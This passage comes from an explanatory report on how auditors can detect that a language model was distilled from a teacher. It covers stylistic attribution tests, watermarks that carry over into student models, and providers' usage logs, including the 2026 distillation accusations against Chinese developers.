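The conversation results also depend on how many patterns the filter removes. On one of the conversation sets, SCOUT identified R1 for all 12 descendants when the filter removed 10% or 15% of patterns, but for only one when it removed none or 25%. On maths, it identified R1 for all 12 at every setting from no filtering to 50%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and describe 10% to 15% as a stable range, but an auditor with a different pool or different prompts would have to check that this range still applied.

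Visible reasoning may have helped too. On one maths set, R1's most distinctive patterns included "Alright, so I have", which reads like the start of a reasoning trace. SCOUT uses only the first 2,000 characters of an answer, so a visible trace may take up most or all of the text the auditor compares. An auditor who sees only final answers from the student or the candidate would have to rely on other patterns.

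### How long the patterns last

Thirteen other public model series give a broader view of persistence because their developers released checkpoints from before distillation, just after it and after later stages of training. The series cover five teachers: R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, QwQ-32B-Preview, GLM-4.6 and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The students range from a model that uses about one billion parameters per token to models with 32 billion.

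For each checkpoint, Jang and colleagues calculated how much closer the model was to its known teacher than to the other candidates on average, then subtracted the same figure for the pre-distillation checkpoint. The result was positive in all 68 measurements, which covered 13 series and two sets of maths prompts. Of these, 26 were taken immediately after distillation and 42 after further training.

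This is good evidence that the patterns often last, but weaker evidence that an auditor could use them to find an unknown teacher, because the researchers knew where to look and had the earlier checkpoint for comparison. A model can move towards its teacher and still be closer to another candidate. The patterns also did not strengthen consistently among the 12 R1 descendants. The margin in R1's favour was larger than the distilled parent's for seven descendants on one maths set and for three on the other.

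The effect also appeared in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. After training on data that included answers from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model was closer to both teachers, and four later versions remained so. A student can therefore carry traces of two teachers, though SCOUT's usual procedure identifies at most one.

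Differences in sampling settings or answer length seem unlikely to explain these patterns. Models differ in their default sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and a student might inherit the effects of those settings instead of its teacher's style. But when Jang and colleagues generated new training data from three teachers with the same settings, all 19 new students trained on it still moved most towards their own teacher. Answer length was not enough to identify teachers either, since comparing character counts identified every student of GPT-OSS-120B but none of Qwen-3-8B's.

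### Abstaining when the teacher is missing

The pool always included R1 for the 12 descendants, so Jang and colleagues tested abstention separately. They trained small students under controlled conditions and ran SCOUT on them with the true teacher in the pool and again without it. The pool held the same four candidates as in the checkpoint-based study. Nineteen students learned from maths answers, following that study's design, and another 19 from conversational answers.

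| | Maths students | Conversation students |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT: teacher detected | 18 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| SCOUT: false positives with the teacher removed | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Checkpoint-based test: teacher detected | 11 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Checkpoint-based test: false positives with the teacher removed | 3 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

Jang and colleagues set the threshold for these results using students built on other starting models, including some students that shared a teacher with the student under test. When they left out every student of the teacher under test, SCOUT still produced no false positives, while the checkpoint-based test produced 10 on maths and 12 on conversation.

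SCOUT became less accurate on maths when the teacher was unfamiliar. Counting each prompt set separately, with and without the true teacher among the candidates, it made 58 correct decisions out of 76, down from 74. On conversation, accuracy hardly changed (69 correct decisions, compared with 68). Requiring both prompt sets to point to the same candidate helped prevent false positives. On maths, after the researchers removed the true teacher, at least one prompt set gave a wrong candidate a statistically significant lead, but the other set did not confirm it.

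SCOUT also detected the teacher of 18 out of 21 somewhat larger students (7 to 8 billion parameters), with no false positives. All of these students are still small by commercial standards, and each had learned from a single teacher immediately before the test.

The filter setting matters even more here than it did for the descendants. When the filter removed 25% of patterns instead of 15%, SCOUT gave false positives for 13 of the 19 smaller maths students, and for all 19 when the teacher was unfamiliar. Removing 50% brought the number back to zero. Because a modest change in one setting can take the test from no false positives to false positives for every student, it needs checking on each new candidate pool before anyone relies on it to accuse a developer.

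As in the checkpoint-based study, the groups are too small to establish a low false-positive rate, and every model tested had a teacher. A regulator would want results for models trained without a teacher before acting on a positive result.

### Other tests that use only text

Independent evidence supports the general idea, though it does not replicate SCOUT. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) introduces ATLAS, which learns the writing patterns of several model families and assigns each text to the family that fits best, or to none if no family explains the text better than an unmodified language model does. ATLAS correctly identified the known teachers of distilled models. It attributed two students of GPT models to GPT even though one was built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B, so the teacher's influence was detectable in both.

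ATLAS identifies a model family, which is too broad for calculating compute if the family includes models of very different sizes. *Who's Behind the Text?* also applies ATLAS to commercial models whose developers have not disclosed any teacher. It can show which family each model's writing most resembles, but nobody outside the developer can check whether distillation is the reason.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) examines whether a classifier can tell a teacher's text from its student's, including after superficial cues are removed and the text is rewritten. It also compares models with versions adapted by adding a small set of trained weights at different strengths. The adapted versions were much easier to distinguish from the original model than from versions with a slightly different strength. Strength is not the same as the amount of training data, but the result suggests that it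 may be far easier to detect from text that a model has changed than to estimate how much. SCOUT's score likewise measures resemblance and cannot be converted into a number of tokens.

A company may want to test only whether a student copied its own model. Jang and colleagues describe one such method, the Distillation Lineage Inspector by Zeng and colleagues (2026), which can work from text alone. The auditor must still distil shadow models for comparison and then train the system that assesses the suspect. Chen and Du's single-teacher test also requires shadow models, as well as likelihoods from the suspect. SCOUT does not require shadow models, but its result depends on which other candidate teachers the auditor includes.

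### Close relatives and missed teachers

The choice of candidates matters most when some of them are related. Jang and colleagues tested the six models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, together with s1.1-32B. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT ranked R1 first for all seven models. When they retested each model with the other six added to the pool, making 16 candidates, SCOUT ranked R1 first for only one. The word-class classifier and both language-model judges also fell to one. Given the right earlier checkpoint, the checkpoint-based test still ranked R1 first for six.

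R1's students probably resemble one another at least as much as they resemble R1. Calibration can correct for a candidate's general closeness to other models, but not for a special similarity between one student and one candidate, which a shared starting model might produce. Dropping the calibration didn't help, since raw distances also identified R1 only once. SCOUT had to name a candidate in this test. An auditor who could abstain might have avoided some of the errors, but would have had no teacher to report in those cases.

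Such relatives are common outside the laboratory. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* points out that the lineages of modern language models are already deeply intertwined, and that candidate teachers may have learned from each other. Leaving the relatives out of the pool would make the result look clearer but not make it more reliable, because one of them might be the real teacher. Jang and colleagues say it is still an open question how an outside auditor should choose the pool.

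Failing to find a teacher doesn't show that the developer didn't use one. The teacher may be missing from the pool of candidates, or the gap between candidates may be too small for the auditor to name one. Later training can also erase the signal.

There is a mathematical limit here that no better method of reading text can overcome. Suppose an auditor wants to tell apart two possible training histories, one with a particular teacher and one without. Jang and colleagues show that

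balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the auditor's success rates under the two histories. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the probabilities of the student's answers differ between the histories, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If TV is 0.2, no text-only test can have a balanced accuracy above 60%. More prompts can increase TV, but if the student behaves identically under both histories, the auditor can do no better than chance, however many prompts they use.

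## Watermarks that a student model picks up in training

A teacher's owner can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking the teacher's outputs, which means secretly making the teacher slightly more likely to use certain words. A student trained on those outputs picks up some of this bias, and anyone with the owner's key can test for it.

A watermark also avoids two weaknesses of stylistic tests. The tester needs no pool of candidate teachers, because the key belongs to a single owner. The tester can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given result, instead of estimating it from a few dozen students whose teachers are known. But the owner must have marked the outputs before the developer collected them, so a watermark introduced today can't reveal training on earlier outputs.

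### How a green-list watermark works

The most widely studied design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, the software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a random number generator, which marks a fixed fraction of the vocabulary as green and the rest as red. The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same green list, but the list looks random to anyone without the key. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. The model turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

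If the green tokens together had probability g before the boost, they now have

g · e^δ / (g · e^δ + 1 − g)

With δ = 3, green tokens that had a combined probability of 25% rise to 87%. But if a red token had a probability of 99.9%, the green tokens rise only from 0.1% to about 2%. The watermark is therefore weaker where the next token is nearly certain, as it often is in computer code, than where many wordings would do.

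To test a text, the key holder works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require access to the model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the score as

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, s the number of green ones, and γ the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25. Chance would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. If the tester counts 80, z is 30 / 6.1 = 4.9. Only a few unmarked texts in a million would score that high.

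The owner can make shorter texts detectable by choosing a smaller green list or a larger δ, but a larger δ also changes the model's wording more.

### The trace in a student

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model can pick up a text watermark from its training data. They call watermarked text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. Other researchers first used the term for images.

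Suppose the key makes "morning" green and "evening" red after the words "in the". The teacher will write "in the morning" unusually often, and a student trained on its answers will learn to do the same. The key produces an unrelated green list after a different pair of words, so the student learns many small preferences, each tied to a context in its training data, rather than a general preference for green tokens. Running the ordinary watermark test on the student's answers is therefore a weak method, because the student has learned no preference for most of the contexts in them.

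Sander and colleagues recreate the right contexts instead. If they have the student's weights, they feed marked text from the teacher through the student and record which token the student predicts at each position. If they can only get text from the student, they prompt it with the teacher's instructions and score only tokens whose preceding words are common in the teacher's marked text.

They also score far more tokens than an ordinary watermark test does. Suppose a student picks green tokens 26% of the time when chance would give 25%. That preference gives a z-score of only 0.3 over 200 tokens, which is too small to distinguish from chance, but about 11 over the 225,000 tokens they used for students with open weights.

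In the main experiment, the teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, wrote 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens. The students were copies of Llama-1-7B, which Meta had trained on different data. The researchers varied the share of marked text in each student's fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. They also distinguished testers who had the student's marked training text from those who had to use fresh text from the same teacher.

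| Access to the student | Tester has the marked training text | Tester has only fresh text from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10^-30 with 1% marked | p below 10^-5 with 5% marked |
| Text only | p below 10^-10 with 1% marked | p below 10^-5 with about 10% marked |

The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the student had never trained on the marked text. At values such as 10^-30, luck isn't a plausible explanation. The p-value doesn't account for errors such as testing the wrong model or using mislabelled text, which are far more likely than luck.

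The tester doesn't need to know exactly which answers the developer kept. With 5% marked data and access to the weights, p was still below 10^-30 when only a tenth of the tester's text had gone into the student's training. A developer who discards nine answers in ten would therefore gain little protection against an owner who had saved all of them. When one in a thousand of the tester's texts had gone into training, p was about 10^-6, close to the result with fresh text.

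The trace also survived some further training. When 10% of a student's training data was watermarked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written conversations raised the average p-value from about 10^-15 to 10^-8. This evidence is much weaker, but still strong.

The p-value doesn't measure how much marked text the student saw. Sander and colleagues trained students on the same fully marked data with different learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the average p-value from about 10^-32 to 10^-58. The p-value also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. In a text-only test, average p-values ranged from about 10^-44 with one preceding token to 0.04 with four. To convert a p-value into a number of tokens, an auditor would need to know all of these settings, including the training settings, which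 the developer chooses.

These experiments also differ from the cases that matter most for a compute threshold. In the hypothetical example of a student near 10^25 FLOP, text from a private run of the teacher made up about 7% of 15 trillion training tokens. Sander and colleagues could detect marked text at that share, but they fine-tuned an already trained model on 14 million tokens. Their results don't establish that the trace would be as clear if the marked text were part of the pre-training data.

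Other watermarks work for a tester who can only get text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits to a dataset so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often. They detected the mark from students' generated text alone, with p below 0.01, even when marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. This method would suit someone who distributes a dataset but doesn't control how the teacher generates text. However, a threshold of 0.01 would falsely flag about one in every hundred tested models that weren't trained on the marked data.

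### Removing repeated text before the test

The z-score is valid only if each scored token is a separate piece of evidence. Because the key always gives the same green list for the same preceding tokens, a phrase that occurs ten times gets the same result, green or red, each time. If a tester counts every phrase in a sample ten times, z rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so an unremarkable score of 1.5 becomes 4.7, which would look like strong evidence of a watermark.

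Copying from the prompt is an even bigger problem. The tester prompts the student with marked text, and language models often repeat phrases from their prompts. When the student does this, its answer will contain too many green tokens even if it was never trained on marked text.

Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. They also skip any position whose preceding tokens have already appeared in the prompt or, when they have the weights, in the text that the student can currently see. To check these rules, they tested students that had not trained on marked data, for which the average p-value should be about 0.5. With both rules, it was 0.46 using weights and 0.42 using text alone. Without the second rule, the averages fell to 0.053 using weights and below 10^-30 using text alone, so the text-only test would have given overwhelming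 but false evidence that these students had trained on marked data.

### Why a secret key controls false positives

If the owner of a teacher model drew a new key at random after a student had finished training, the student's predictions would already be fixed, so each would be green with probability γ, whatever the student's style. The same holds for a student that has never trained on text marked with the real key. A tester who requires p to be below 10^-5 should therefore wrongly flag at most about one in 100,000 such students.

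Stylistic tests have no equivalent calculation, and they can confuse a teacher with closely related models. A watermark test should avoid this confusion, because a related model that was never trained on watermarked text should have no bias toward the green tokens.

The calculation depends on how the owner prepares the test text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns of a selection bias in the version of the test that feeds marked text through the student. A model that never trained on the marked text may still predict green tokens at a rate above γ if it writes much like the model that generated the text. An auditor could check for this bias by running the same text through models that can't have trained on it, such as models released before the teacher.

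A correct positive result shows only that the student trained on text marked with a particular key. The developer may have collected that text from the open web without querying the teacher. Human writing can also carry the mark if its author asked a watermarked model to edit it, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The European rule lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so a positive result doesn't establish whether any generation compute counts.

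### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

Green-list watermarks raise the probabilities that the model assigns to some words. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Google instead uses a method called SynthID-Text, and Anthropic uses a watermark based on it. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, gives each a number derived from the key and the preceding tokens, and picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. In one configuration, any single response is as likely as it would be without the watermark.

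It wasn't obvious that a student would pick up such a mark. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a follow-up from Meta to the 2024 work on radioactivity, tested SynthID alongside two similar methods. One of these, Gumbel-max, gives every token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, derived from the key and the preceding tokens, and picks the token with the highest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for the token. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and the number 0.5, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and the number 0.8. A scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and B scores 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so the model writes B. With another key, A might win. Averaged over all possible keys, A wins exactly 60% of the time, so the model's probabilities are intact. The key holder can still detect the mark, because the chosen tokens have unusually high numbers.

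A drawback of Gumbel-max is that the same prompt and key always give the same answer. TextSeal, the third method in the comparison, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

For the distillation experiment, a 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote reasoning traces for 5,000 maths problems, once with each of the three watermarks and once without a watermark. The researchers discarded traces that were wrong or repetitive and those for problems the student could already solve. They then fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the roughly 2,000 to 2,400 traces that remained for each method.

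All three watermarks passed to the student models. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2.1 × 10^-84, and giving more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible next words lowered it to 3.7 × 10^-110. Watermarking did not visibly hurt the students' maths performance. They solved 75% to 80% of a standard set of school maths problems, compared with 75.5% for the student trained on unmarked traces and 64.5% for the model before this training.

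This is the most direct evidence that a watermark of the kind now in commercial use can reveal distillation, but the test conditions were close to ideal. Every trace in the student's fine-tuning data was marked, and the testers had both the student's weights and the exact traces it had trained on. Detection would be much harder for a rival company with only text access and no record of the traces. The settings that Google and Anthropic use may also differ from those in the experiment.

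Watermarks have an advantage over the checkpoint-based test when a provider hides its model's reasoning. That test failed to identify R1 from final answers alone, but a provider can watermark any text it releases, including summaries and answers, though very short answers would carry little signal.

### Choosing words that a student will learn

An ordinary green list boosts every green token equally, even ones that a student would almost never write. Boosting those unlikely tokens damages the text and teaches the student little. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates the watermark on tokens likely to affect the student.

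Since the owner doesn't know who will distil the teacher, the method uses a small open model, the proxy, to stand in for the student. At each position, the software estimates how much training the proxy on a given token would raise its overall preference for green tokens. After some simplification, the adjustment to token t's score is proportional to

Δ_t = q_t · (1 − L) if t is green, and −q_t · L if t is red

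where q_t is the proxy's probability for the token and L its total probability for green tokens. The owner multiplies Δ_t by a strength setting, λ. Here is an example with an invented vocabulary of four words:

| Token | Colour | Proxy's probability q | Ordinary green-list boost | Antidistillation adjustment Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | green | 0.40 | δ | 0.220 |
| thus | green | 0.05 | δ | 0.028 |
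| hence | red | 0.50 | 0 | −0.225 |
| ergo | red | 0.05 | 0 | −0.023 |

The ordinary method favours "thus" as strongly as "so", while the new one mainly favours "so" over "hence", a choice the student model will often have to make.

To test a student, Xu and colleagues measure how much probability it gives to green tokens on average, g, across n contexts with different final tokens. They then calculate a deliberately cautious p-value:

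p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With γ = 0.5 and g = 0.51, 10,000 contexts give a p-value of 0.14, while 100,000 give 2 × 10^-9.

The teacher model had 7 billion parameters, and each student had 3 billion. In the most realistic setting, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the tester could sample the student's text but didn't have its training data. The researchers trained 100 students on marked maths answers and 100 on unmarked answers from the same teacher. At a threshold that produced no false positives, the new method detected 55% of the students trained on marked answers, compared with 24% for an ordinary green list that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about as much.

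The controls suit this question better than those in the stylistic studies because they learned from the same teacher as the other students and differed only in the watermark. A perfect stylistic test would therefore have flagged all 200 students. Zero false positives among 100 controls could still mean a true false-positive rate of about 3%. The calculated p-value was never lower than the observed false-positive rate, as the theory predicts.

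The watermark considerably lowers the quality of the teacher's answers. At the setting that gave the 55% detection rate, the teacher answered 67% of the maths problems correctly, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting and only about 40% at a much stronger one. Few companies would sell noticeably worse answers to every customer to catch the occasional distiller. Xu and colleagues suggest that a provider might watermark only its answers to requests that look like an attempt to copy the model. The student would then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and their tests show that the evidence weakens as the marked share falls.

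A more tentative proposal ties the hidden signature to the teacher's internal activity. The owner selects neurons and fine-tunes the teacher so that, whenever one of them is active, a secret set of tokens becomes slightly more or less likely. The tester then checks whether the same shifts appear in the student. In a first small trial, the signature was clear in a student that had copied the teacher's probabilities, but it missed the threshold the researchers had set in a student trained only on the teacher's text, which is all that most distillers of closed models can get.

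### Marking the weights of a mixture-of-experts model

All the sampling watermarks so far depend on software that runs alongside the model, and a thief who copies the weights can leave that software out. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) puts the watermark into the weights, using a feature of mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them.

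The owner uses a secret seed to choose one fixed green list and three experts in the later layers of the network, then trains those experts to favour green tokens. The rest of the model stays as it was. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to see where the router would have used the secret experts, and counts the green tokens that follow those positions. The owner also keeps an unmarked copy of the model to calculate how many green tokens to expect. With H green tokens observed, and μ_t as the unmarked model's total probability for green tokens at position t, the score is

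Z = (H − Σμ_t) / √(Σμ_t(1 − μ_t))

Suppose the secret experts were active at 110 positions in a 300-token text, and the unmarked model gave green tokens a 25% chance at each. The expected number of green tokens is 27.5, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If there are 42, Z is about 3.2.

For the distillation test, two marked models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each continued 40,000 passages of web text, and the researchers trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. These students have no experts at all, but they still picked up the mark:

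| Teacher | Texts flagged from students of the marked teacher | Texts flagged from students of the unmarked teacher |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.1% | 1.3% |

These are rates for individual texts. An auditor can generate as many texts from a student as needed, and pooling them could in principle give a much clearer answer. But the green list never changes in this design, and a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text might still favor some of the words on it. That bias would recur across texts, so an auditor who pooled them would need to check that control students didn't accumulate high scores too.

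Tokens within a text aren't independent, so te Lintelo and colleagues don't derive an exact p-value from Z. They set the threshold using four kinds of innocent text: human writing, the unmarked model's output, another model family's output, and output from a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the same model. They aimed for a 1% false-positive rate, but the rate for control students was slightly higher. They recommend adding such students to the calibration set. Their method therefore loses part of the advantage a secret key normally gives and relies on calibration, as stylistic tests do.

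Detecting the watermark requires reasonably long texts, and the method identifies only about half of marked texts when they are 100 tokens long. The watermark lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points across the eight models tested, and by 1.8 points on programming tasks. As with the other designs, rewriting the marked text can weaken the evidence.

### Which providers mark their text

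The largest known deployments of text watermarks are recent. Nemecek and colleagues report that Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic watermarks all text from every Claude model released after 2 August 2026, and users can't turn the watermark off. OpenAI built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it had decided not to release it, partly because users could remove it and because even a low false-positive rate would affect many people.

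Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The code accepts watermarking as one technique among several, so a company that has signed it doesn't necessarily watermark its text.

These deployments leave large gaps for an auditor. Anyone who trained on Claude's answers before August 2026 trained on unmarked text, and older Claude models may still produce it. A distiller would probably buy text in bulk through an API, and Google's deployment in consumer products doesn't establish that such text carries the mark. Nemecek and colleagues also found that detection on code was close to chance when they tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models.

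No provider appears to offer regulators a test of student models. Signatories of the European code have committed to providing detection systems, and Anthropic has promised a public service for checking whether a text carries its mark. But a yes or no for each text usually wouldn't reveal the trace in a student, because a tester needs to choose the contexts, score hundreds of thousands of tokens and leave out repetitions. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic alone will control its service, and that no outsider can currently inspect either company's keys, settings or error rates. They call for accredited auditors with access to all of these.

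### Who should hold the key

If only the teacher's owner holds the key, the accuser is the only one who can run the test. An owner who wanted to implicate a competitor could try thousands of keys, report the one that gave the strongest result and claim to have used it all along. A regulator could prevent this by asking providers to deposit their keys, or a cryptographic fingerprint of each key, before any dispute arises. An auditor could then confirm that the owner chose the key in advance, and repeat the test.

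Giving the key to outsiders also has risks. Someone with the key could check whether an attempt to remove the mark had succeeded, or write marked text and slip it into a competitor's training data. Testing for the mixture-of-experts watermark requires both the marked and the unmarked model as well as the key. Few companies would hand over these models, so a regulator might have to supervise a test on the owner's premises.

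If a company uses one watermark key for all its models, a positive test identifies the company but not the model, so the auditor can't tell whether to count the compute of a large teacher or a small one. A separate key for each model would solve that problem.

A separate key for each customer would also identify the account that collected the data. An owner who searched through 1,000 such keys would have to multiply the lowest p-value by 1,000 to allow for the extra chances of a coincidence, but a p-value of 10^-30 would still be only 10^-27. The main obstacle is privacy, because the same keys would let the company trace any sufficiently long text to the customer who generated it. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a person, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can confirm this, because text marked with one shared key looks the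 same to outsiders as text marked with a different key for each customer.

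## What the teacher's own usage logs can show

A company that sells access to a teacher model can keep a record of every request, so it doesn't need a watermark to find out what the model wrote. One reason to rely on these usage logs is that they are made when the model generates the data. Unlike tests of the student, they can also show how many tokens the teacher generated, including those in answers that the distiller later threw away.

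In 2026, American AI companies and security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale. Anthropic, which published the most detailed accusations, based them largely on its own traffic records. It released totals and descriptions but not the logs.

### What a log records

A useful log entry would record the account, the time, the exact model version, and the prompt and answer, with the number of tokens in each. Companies that charge by the token need these counts for billing anyway. The account is also linked to payment details and to the IP addresses that the requests came from.

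Suppose a customer sends the teacher a coding question of 1,800 tokens. The teacher writes 5,400 tokens of hidden reasoning and then an answer of 800 tokens, so it processes 8,000 tokens in total. An auditor who found only the answer in a student's training data would miss 90% of those tokens, while the teacher's owner could read the full figure from its log.

The log also distinguishes between models that a stylistic test might confuse, and the owner knows each model's size. It doesn't show whether the customer trained a model on the answers or later published them, and both affect the European count.

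### Recognising coordinated collection

A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an example prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

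The company then looks for links between accounts. In traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, Anthropic reported identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It interpreted these as load balancing, which spreads requests over many accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. American security agencies also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance and subscriptions used far more than one subscriber would normally need.

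Establishing whom coordinated accounts work for takes further evidence. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata reportedly led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. For a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch quickly to a new model, so the move supports the attribution only alongside the other evidence.

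### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused the three laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave a total for each laboratory, the skills each had targeted and the kinds of evidence behind the attribution. It published no log extracts or token counts, and its example prompt only approximates the real ones. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the attributions but gave no measured error rate.

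OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the letter describes "third-party routers", unauthorised resellers and pipelines that combine data generation, cleaning and training on preferences. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Outsiders can't use these claims about methods to estimate how much text DeepSeek collected. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* observed that American companies such as OpenAI had long accused DeepSeek without explaining their evidence in detail, unlike Anthropic. Google put one campaign against its Gemini models at more than 100,000 prompts, according to Computer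 Weekly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusations to seven laboratories:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
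| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September report describes the methods in more detail. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. But the report only describes the evidence for the distillation campaigns. It lists no identifiers that other investigators can check, such as the internet domains and network address it gives for a network of fake dating apps.

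The figures for Alibaba show why the underlying records matter. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, or about 640,000 a day, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. To reach 151 million for May to July, the traffic after 5 June would have had to average at least 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, against a reported peak of nearly 3 million. Either the traffic more than tripled and stayed high, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The September report doesn't explain the difference.

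The US government made its own accusation that month, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. A compute report that left out the teacher's work would have the same gap, but the agencies' profile of DeepSeek doesn't give a figure for the missing amount.

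That profile lists teachers, dates and skills as findings, without account records or a token count for each teacher. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. They date R1 to early 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant a later version of R1 or V3. A compute calculation would need to match each teacher to the right version of each student, which the profile doesn't do.

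In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on "early evidence", that new defences had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three measures: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and the safety system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

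That rate measures wrongly blocked requests and does not show how often Anthropic names the wrong laboratory. The claimed reduction is also hard to verify from outside. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if a distiller learned to look like an ordinary customer, the figures would show a reduction even though the extraction had continued.

### How China and the companies replied

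Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded to the agencies' advisory by calling the claims groundless and stigmatising, and urged the United States to stop making them, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also promised countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese developers.

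Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Z.ai also did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times. The lack of an immediate response is not evidence for or against the claims in either case.

Other critics point out that the accusers have themselves trained on material without permission. Computer Weekly cites Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not explain by its deadline how their own conduct differed. This objection challenges the accusers' moral position but has no bearing on whether their logs are accurate.

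### From collected text to a trained model

A log can prove that an account collected a model's output, but a developer can use that output for many things besides training. Anthropic describes several. It says that Moonshot passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and that it saved "at least a portion" of the relayed exchanges for training. Answers that were only shown to customers did not train a student model, but they would look the same in the log as those saved for training.

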